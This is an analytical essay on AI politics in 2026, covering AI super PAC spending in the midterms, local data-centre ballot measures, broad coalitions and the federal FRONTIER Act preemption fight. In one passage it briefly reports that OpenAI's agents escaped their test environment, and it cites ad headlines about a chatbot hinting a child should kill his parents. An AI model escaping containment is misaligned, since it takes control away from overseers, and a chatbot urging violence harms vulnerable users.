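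The AI groups spent most of their federal money well before November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, put $50.7 million into primaries. By 29 October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres. Spending early also makes sense because the primary decides who goes to Congress in a safe seat, and primary voters can't simply follow the party label. Whatever the reason, the November results provide little evidence of what AI money can do in a close race.

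### The fight over New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a degree in computer science who had sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025 to replace Jerry Nadler, a retiring congressman. The district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest income per person in the country and is so Democratic that the primary would probably decide who won the seat. Leading the Future had just begun looking for someone to make an example of. In one of its early advertisements, the group argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

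By March, the network had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, and the Public First side had spent about $600,000 supporting him. A poll that Public First Action gave to Transformer put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). The poll came from a group that wanted Bores to win, but it suggests the race was open.

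Both sides then spent far more. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks for and against Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes every super PAC on the AI safety side and gets a higher total, with $19 million spent for Bores, whom the industry had set out to defeat, and $8 million against him.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Schlossberg was a distant third. Lasher had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, but no large sum from an AI group. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

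A supporter of Leading the Future could point out that the candidate it targeted lost. But when asked about the loss, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework for AI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the attacks backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in a post that Encode AI reproduces that it was reasonable to argue the industry should have supported Bores, because Lasher favours a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not.

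Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks failed. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. An opinion article in Common Dreams called the defeat "a rallying cry, not a cautionary tale" for Democrats.

Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores famous. How many votes they gained him is harder to know, since $19 million of advertising in his favor would also have raised his standing. The result also can't show whether Manhattan's Democrats support frontier AI rules, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores also supported, and promised to pursue much the same agenda in Congress.

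The attack might still have deterred legislators elsewhere from pursuing AI bills, since, as Kovacevich points out, these groups spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. The early signs suggest it didn't, though nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write. In the same week as Bores's defeat, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate after campaigning against AI money. A month later, Illinois's governor signed the audit law.

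### How safe seats inflate a success rate

Both networks had strong records before and after Bores lost. When CNBC counted, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was with Bores.

The record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, shows why such numbers can mislead. After the midterms, its spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (92%). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

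Any group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. A group that backs 80 such candidates and wins only half of 20 close races will win 90 of 100. Backing another 100 certain winners would raise its rate to 95%. Small donations to safe incumbents may earn some goodwill, but they don't change who is elected to Congress.

Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races in the general election, including the Ohio Senate race, where crypto groups spent $64 million to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. In 2024 Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's defeat within hours, which helped to convince legislators that opposing crypto was dangerous. Brown's win in 2026 damages Fairshake's reputation for defeating its opponents. However, Ohio swung towards Republicans in 2024 and the country swung towards Democrats in 2026, so neither result is good evidence about the effect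 of the spending.

The AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's March Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to Brown (2026), *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*.

### The November record

Gage gives the results for each network in the general election, leaving aside most of the safe seats.

| Network | Candidates | Result |
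|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, supporting | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All three lost |
| Public First, supporting Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida), Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Four lost, Ricketts won |
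| Tomorrow Together, opposing | Jon Husted (Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate), and the House Republicans Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, opposing | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (California) | All five lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive race, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed the losing Republicans in the Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas Senate races. In its Kansas advertisement, the group promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

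The table makes the record look slightly neater than it was. According to White, Leading the Future spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary, which she won. Public First likewise spent $960,000 on Marques's primary, which he won. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Singer. Gage doesn't list that race among the competitive ones, but the seat doesn't seem to have been safe either.

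Public First's results are the most useful for judging the effect of the money, because the network supported candidates of both parties for the same cause. Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost. If voters had chosen candidates for supporting AI safety, those Republicans should have done better. Party seems to explain these results much better than AI does. The same seems true of Leading the Future, whose three losing candidates were all Republicans.

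### Whether ten defeats are evidence

The AI Populists' record looks the most impressive, because all ten candidates their groups attacked lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, attacked six, and Guardrails Alliance attacked five. The groups can claim 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Husted twice because both attacked him.

Most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each had a 90% chance of losing without any spending by either group, and the races were independent, the chance of all ten losing would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a perfect record would be unremarkable.

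Races aren't independent, though, because a national wave pushes all of a party's candidates in the same direction. This makes a clean sweep more likely. The second column below gives the chance of ten defeats if the races are independent. The third assumes a 50% chance of a wave that hurts all ten candidates. The percentages for each candidate are invented.

| Average chance that each target loses | Ten defeats, separate races | Ten defeats, shared wave |
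|---|---|---|
| 90% (98% in a wave, 82% otherwise) | 35% | 48% |
| 70% (95% in a wave, 45% otherwise) | 3% | 30% |

Even if each candidate has a 70% chance of defeat, all ten lose nearly a third of the time once the possibility of a wave is included, so ten defeats out of ten are not strong evidence of the groups' influence. 2026 was a wave year, and given the wave, the chance of ten defeats is about 82% in the first row and 60% in the second, even if the groups had no effect.

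Ninety per cent is probably too high for some of the targets. Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932, so few people would have given Marshall such poor odds a year before the vote. But the groups did not have to choose their targets that early. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million campaign against Husted and Marshall only 11 days before the vote. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats announced another $4 million of advertising about AI in four swing House districts five days before the vote. Groups that choose targets that late can see which candidates are already in trouble, and they have little time to change many minds.

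Gomez's defeat is the only result that a Democratic wave can't explain, since he was a Democratic incumbent in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance said in October that it would oppose candidates from both parties (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). If it had attacked ten Democrats like Gomez and ten Republicans, its record would be much stronger evidence of its influence. But AI-sceptic groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

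This evidence doesn't show that the advertisements failed. They may have won thousands of votes, and a few thousand can decide a House race. A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with others who held similar districts but faced no AI advertisements, to see whether the targeted Republicans lost more support. It would be even better to choose at random which of twenty vulnerable candidates to attack, but campaign managers would probably not agree to that.

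The industry's three defeats are also too few to show that Leading the Future's support hurt its candidates. If each of the three had a 70% chance of losing, all of them would lose about a third of the time, even in separate races.

### The votes on data centres

The clearest result of the night came from local ballot measures on data centres. Towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 of them, almost half in Ohio, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. Some of the successful measures were bans or moratoriums, including a ban that Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its city charter. Others were milder, such as one in Perry, Ohio, that sets financial and operating conditions for large data centres whose owners want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

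Voters in these contests had no party label to follow and no other issue to weigh, and many of them were giving up tax revenue and construction work. That makes the measures better evidence than the defeat of a Republican senator, and in some ways better than a poll, where respondents give up nothing by answering. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Kovacevich warning against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate." His warning is well founded for congressional races but much less so for Edgewater.

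Kovacevich also points out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data centre bans won more often than those who supported them. But candidates for governor run on many issues, and those who opposed bans may have run in states that were easier for Democrats to win. The populists' 11 out of 11 figure has the same weakness.

The 41 places were not a representative sample of the country. Some of the measures were responses to particular projects, so they reached the ballot where people were already angry. Results elsewhere could have been much more even than 40–1, although national polls also find large majorities against having a data centre nearby.

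A local ban also does little about the dangers that AI safety advocates fear most, because a developer that loses in Edgewater can build in another county and train equally capable models there. If enough places refused, construction would slow and become more expensive, which some advocates would welcome. But the people who voted for these measures were not deciding whether anyone should test the models.

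### What voters were offered on catastrophic risk

Very few voters in 2026 could choose between a candidate who supported rules on catastrophic AI risk and one who opposed them in a race where little else was at stake. The Bores race came closest, but its winner also supported the rules.

Campaigns did talk about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, and cites estimates that campaigns spent about $60 million on them. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message unless their own tests had shown that it worked. The argument is fair, but campaigns also copy one another, and the operatives who told the New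 York Post that data centre messages were failing had presumably seen tests too.

Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight also found some that warned of AI's dangers, but this was not the main theme. The victory speeches had a similar emphasis. "I do not work for data centers," Sherrod Brown told supporters in Ohio, in a speech included in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026). The NBC exit poll asked about data centres, not about audits or bioweapons. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

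Leicht's predictions were fairly accurate. Bores lost, as Leicht expected, and other issues have made the results hard to interpret. His suggestion that the election might be "fairly quiet" on AI was wrong about data centres but closer to the truth about catastrophic risk.

The election gave supporters of frontier AI rules one clear piece of good news. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco, the center of the industry he had tried to regulate. Because the seat is safely Democratic, his victory can't show that AI regulation wins votes, but it does show that a politician can fight AI companies for years and still win higher office.

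Legislators elsewhere now have less reason to fear Leading the Future than they did when it launched with about $100 million. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After its losses, the network promised "a multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028, and with $20 million left and rich donors, it can afford to try again. The number of members of the new Congress who sponsor or cosponsor a frontier AI bill in 2027 will be a better measure of whether the threat has faded.

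## What broad alliances win and what they cost

Candidates in the 2026 midterms talked much more about data centres and billionaires than about catastrophic risk. AI safety advocates who want a law on frontier AI will therefore need help from humanist constituencies, whose members mostly became concerned about AI for other reasons. Such alliances helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. In the summer of 2026 they faced a harder choice over a federal bill that offered AI safety advocates much of what they wanted but would have overridden state laws their allies valued.

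### Who belongs to the alliance

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. More than 100,000 people signed it within weeks.

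The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has a far broader scope. The institute helped to organise it, and its announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), describes several drafting workshops and a meeting in New Orleans to ratify the text. About 90 people came to that meeting in January without knowing who else would be there, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The organisers deliberately left out AI companies, which had been prominent at the institute's 2017 conference.

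The organisations that support the declaration include:

- **Unions.** The American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, and the actors' and writers' unions.
- **Religious groups.** The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed it as an individual.
- **Family and parents' groups.** Parents RISE! and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.
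- **Progressive groups.** Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America.

The declaration has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, protection of human experience, liberty, and company accountability. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels telling people whether they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. It would also ban superintelligence on much the same conditions as the 2025 statement.

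Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Agreement with such broad statements is weak evidence that people would support a particular law. Signing the declaration also commits an organisation to little. It does not oblige a teachers' union to lobby for a ban on superintelligence, or an AI safety group to lobby for labels on chatbots.

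Pope Leo XIV has given religious people a reason to care about AI that does not depend on party. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In a message published in January 2026, he warned about chatbots that imitate affection and about the power of a handful of companies. These themes are closer to the concerns of unions and parents than to testing frontier models, although Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A pope can make a subject respectable among Catholics of both parties, but it is unclear how many have changed their minds about AI because of Leo.

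### Whether mixed coalitions succeed more often

Political scientists have found that an unusual mix of allies can help a lobbying campaign, though not always.

Most bills in Congress fail because a committee never considers them. Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) studied which bills committees do consider, using records of the positions interest groups took on about 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and the size of their campaign contributions did not have the same effect. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and see varied support as a sign that a bill can pass.

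Wiebke Marie Junk (2019) compared what lobbying coalitions wanted with what governments did on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of groups, such as businesses and charities, did better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but worse on issues that attracted little. Having varied members shows politicians that support is broad, which matters most when many people are watching. But varied members have to spend time agreeing on a position, and they may get little in return when few people are watching.

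Robin Phinney's 2017 book *Strange Bedfellows* looks at groups that represent poor people in American social policy, particularly during the welfare reform of 1996. These groups had little money and few votes to offer. Phinney argues that they gained influence by working with organisations unlike themselves, which brought expertise and contacts they lacked. The comparison is still useful for AI safety groups, which now have plenty of money but few members of their own.

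None of these researchers could assign allies to bills at random, so some bills may have attracted an odd mixture of supporters and passed for the same reason, that they were mild and threatened nobody. Junk's result suggests that a diverse coalition helps when the public is paying attention, as it is to AI in general. That advantage may not extend to the rules for auditing a frontier model, which hardly anyone pays attention to.

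A diverse coalition finds it easier to stop a law than to agree on one. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of accepting a given compromise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 51% with three members, but only about 11% with ten. To oppose a bill together, members only need to dislike it, and their reasons can differ.

### Shared words and different aims

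In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described one kind of mixed alliance, using the example of laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a lasting financial reason to defend them.

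Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear the technology as Baptists and AI executives who want protection from competitors as bootleggers. The organisers in New Orleans kept AI companies out, but the alliance still involves financial interests. Actors and writers would gain from rules on payment for training data, and Anthropic is a major donor to Public First Action, which has close ties to one of the main AI safety groups in Washington. Having something to gain does not make any of them insincere, but it does affect what they will insist on when someone drafts a law. Yandle's theory suggests that members with money at stake will read the draft more closely than members who joined on principle.

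Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a different problem in a 2023 essay on the word "consciousness". Critch had asked about thirty people what they meant by it and got more than a dozen different answers, though nearly all of them agreed that consciousness was valuable. Critch called this a conflationary alliance, in which members agree on a word but mean different things by it. They have a reason not to clear up the confusion, because they might discover that they disagree.

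The slogan "Humans must stay in control of AI" could hold a broad alliance together. A teacher might take it to mean that software should not grade essays, a pastor that machines should not have the standing of persons, and a safety researcher that engineers must be able to shut a model down. All three can support the slogan, but they will discover their disagreements when a legislator offers one of these things and asks them to give up another. The 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration reduce this problem somewhat, because specific demands are harder to misunderstand, but the declaration does not rank them.

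### The federal bill of 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had called an earlier plan for a ten-year moratorium "morally bankrupt". Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

Opponents organised before they had seen draft text. On 21 May, in a letter published by Tech Oversight Project (2026), a coalition asked Trahan to reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA).

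GAAIA's safety provisions would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, carry them out and report serious incidents. The bill would also have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI, permanent by law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The center would have licensed outside auditors to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, a judgment Illinois's auditors do not make.

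*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), written for LawAI, makes the most detailed case for these provisions. Companies choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law, so auditors can compete by being undemanding. Illinois has no explicit power to write rules against this, while GAAIA would have let a federal agency set standards for auditors and revoke their licences. California's disclosure law has a similar weakness, since xAI complies with it by publishing a brief, general plan. Bullock also found gaps in GAAIA, which barely protected whistleblowers and did not clearly require a company to act if an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

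In return, GAAIA would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It exempted general laws and, in vague terms, rules about what happens after a model's release. It was unclear which state laws would survive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's audit bill would survive but that a California law on disclosing training data would not. Bullock expected the bill to block the frontier laws of all three states and thought courts would probably read it as blocking more. He also thought that most AI safety groups, and some child-safety groups, would have dropped their opposition if the draft had clearly replaced only the frontier laws.

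The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". The service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, the Center for Biological Diversity and more than 100 other groups signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led 203 state legislators in another letter, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from State Sen. Michael Moore's office. The legislators worried about the draft's effect on state laws, including those on training AI with copyrighted work. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, a technology industry group, disliked the draft for the opposite reason and objected to its audits.

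### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group with ties to the Public First network, paid for two ads in Trahan's district. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes both and puts the cost at six figures. One ad followed footage of 1960s civil rights marches with the claim that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan was "taking their side". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a boy's suicide, a chatbot that hinted a child should kill his parents, and a school shooting.

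ARI's president, Brad Carson, was more measured in the Boston Globe. He acknowledged that the draft did not ban every state AI law and kept many rules on released models. Trahan replied that she was making the toughest state laws national, and that states could help enforce them.

The advertisements were misleading about the likely effect of the draft. Most state laws on chatbots and discrimination deal with how companies deploy AI, and the draft's text exempted laws on deployment. ARI did have a reasonable worry, because a company decides during training how much a chatbot will flatter a lonely teenager, and a court might have treated a law against such flattery as a regulation of development. But the advertisements did not explain this worry or mention that the draft contained safety rules.

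It is also hard to say how many constituents were angry. According to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, a petition against preemption had gathered over 4,000 signatures in Massachusetts, which has about seven million people. The Tech Oversight Project's polls showed wide opposition in both sponsors' districts, but the group published them the day the draft came out, and its summary described the bill as an effort to weaken protections.

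### What changed in seven weeks

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It dropped the parts of GAAIA on education and the workforce and changed most of the terms in dispute. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* compares the two versions, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains the new one.

| | GAAIA draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
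|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| State laws protecting children | Not clearly exempt | Exempt |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Usual maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

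The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

Several critics of the draft welcomed the new version. Encode, which had helped launch the petition against preemption, called it "meaningfully better", and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. TechNet, an industry group, welcomed it cautiously. But in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the override would begin immediately, while the federal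 audit system would take years to set up. The Illinois audits, due to begin in 2028, might then never happen. He also objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

The revision helped the allies of AI safety groups by explicitly protecting the laws they cared about most, on children and on how companies use AI. AI safety groups got stronger federal rules but stood to lose the state frontier laws permanently rather than for three years. Leicht had expected a broad alliance to sacrifice the frontier provisions first, but in this case the revision expanded them.

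The alliance cannot take all the credit. The sponsors had published a draft to collect criticism, and LawAI had supplied much of it, in technical detail. Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix the sections on whistleblowers and audits. News also helped, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment in the week the bill came out. One Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited a breakout of this kind in her statement (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another sponsor, Scott Peters, thanked civil society advocates for their input, but he may have meant those who sent comments more than those who bought advertisements.

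Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee in early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Leicht's criticism and the case for the opponents

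Leicht wrote about the campaign in July, before he welcomed the revised bill as "actually worth going for". In *The Flood*, he accepts that GAAIA was unlikely to pass whatever AI safety groups did, but he is more concerned about the lesson for other politicians. A member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions on jobs or copyright has now seen what happened to Trahan, a Democrat who had been on the advocates' side a year earlier, and may decide to stay away from AI altogether.

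Leicht traces the campaign to two decisions. AI safety groups believed that time was on their side, so they wanted to defeat any early deal. They had also committed to the alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium, most of whose members would never trade state laws for frontier rules. He doesn't call either decision unreasonable, but he thinks the alliance is suited to delay and cannot easily do anything else. He fears that AI safety's champions will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He proposes more independent groups, with different allies and donors, so that at least some can support a deal when others refuse it.

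Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that states have protected people while Congress has done nothing. Its *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* calls state lawmakers a "backstop" for the past two decades and warns against restricting them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft bill would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". ARI did not oppose every federal law, and *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out its minimum conditions for one.

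The result supports ARI on one important point, because holding out did not kill the deal and the offer seven weeks later was better on most counts. Leicht's worry about other politicians is harder to check. GAAIA had six sponsors in June, and the FRONTIER Act had the same six in early September, so the campaign did not scare any of them off, but nobody else had joined. The advertisements may have deterred other members, or few may have wanted to take a position on AI just before an election.

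ARI could probably have achieved much of the same result without the advertisements, by relying on Carson's newspaper article and the letters from state legislators, which criticized the draft accurately. If so, the advertisements added little pressure and created a risk to future deals. Someone who thinks members of Congress respond only to threats will disagree.

### Against AI or against superintelligence

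AI safety advocates also disagree about how much an alliance should ask its members to believe. Some would campaign against AI in general, because opposition to AI art, chatbots in schools and robot weapons is a simpler message than opposition to superintelligence, which does not yet exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, rejects this approach. *Keep the Coalition Large*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues for an alliance against superintelligence alone.

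MIRI argues that every extra demand removes potential members. A film-maker who uses AI, an illustrator who hates it and an air force officer who wants drones can all oppose a machine that might kill them. If the alliance takes a side on art or drones, it loses one of them without bringing a ban any closer. MIRI compares this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and negotiated over nuclear weapons even though each considered the other a terrible threat. It is happy for people to campaign on other AI issues separately.

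The Statement on Superintelligence takes this narrow approach, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration takes the broader one. Someone who thinks AI systems may one day deserve legal protection could sign the statement but not the declaration, which rules out AI personhood. But Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Richard Branson signed both, so advocates can run a narrow campaign and a broad one at the same time. An alliance against AI in general would also have trouble attracting the many Americans who use AI and want it regulated.

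MIRI's plan also has a weakness, because it relies on groups such as unions and parents' groups spending their limited time on a danger that their members rank low, with a lower risk of extinction as the only benefit in return. That is a strong reason to join for anyone who believes in the danger, but other groups will want help with their own causes, which brings back the bargaining that MIRI hopes to avoid.

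A coalition with a narrow aim can also have unreliable partners. A ban on superintelligence would require an agreement with China and an international body to verify compliance. Nationalists who would gladly stop Silicon Valley may refuse inspectors. Some AI safety advocates think such drastic demands are realistic only if allies understand why superintelligence would be hard to control, and that talking about present harms takes time away from explaining this. Others accept allies who want to stop superintelligence for any reason.

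### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people in the AI Ethics camp have had the opposite worry, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. If they were right, allying with AI safety advocates would damage their cause.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic AI risks, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, people were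 more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that one worry does not simply push out another in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the participants read a few headlines once, and a person can worry about two things without giving up either. But a committee that uses its only AI hearing of the year for bioweapons has none left for hiring software. Donors and reporters have to make similar choices.

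The experiments also don't show how a long campaign about present harms would affect concern about extinction. The advertisements in Massachusetts are one small example of attention going to present harms. A frontier safety organisation paid for them to reach voters about a frontier safety bill, but they featured suicide, discrimination and a school shooting.

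## Whether AI policy is becoming a party issue

The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws included Republican governors and labour unions. Such alliances are much harder to build once an issue divides the parties, as climate change now does in the United States. Polls give mixed evidence on whether AI is becoming such an issue. Democrats and Republicans want similar rules, but Democrats have become more worried.

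### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters have time to study a bill on AI audits, so many rely on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what to think. An issue tends to become partisan in stages. Leaders of one party take a position, and leaders of the other attack it. Voters without a firm view adopt their party's position. Legislators who cooperate with the other party then risk losing a primary, so fewer do, and voters see an even sharper contrast between the parties.

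Cues from the other party also affect opinion. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an invented trade agreement. Support fell when people heard that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. In an experiment reported in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, correcting false claims made vaccines seem less harmful only when the correction came from the respondent's own party. If opinion on AI works the same way, some Republicans will like a safety rule less once they learn that Democrats want it.

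The details of a bill can also set off a party fight. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied early AI laws in three states. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required the software to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor changed the bill to require only openness about how the software works, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, civil rights and consumer groups fought insurers over a bill on discrimination by algorithms, and legislators split along party lines. A year later, a Colorado bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it.

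Jacobson and her co-authors also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the figures are rough. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no clear difference between the parties, but 67% of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a similar party divide among local officials. The state figures suggest that politicians can agree that AI needs rules but disagree about what those rules should be.

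### The climate precedent

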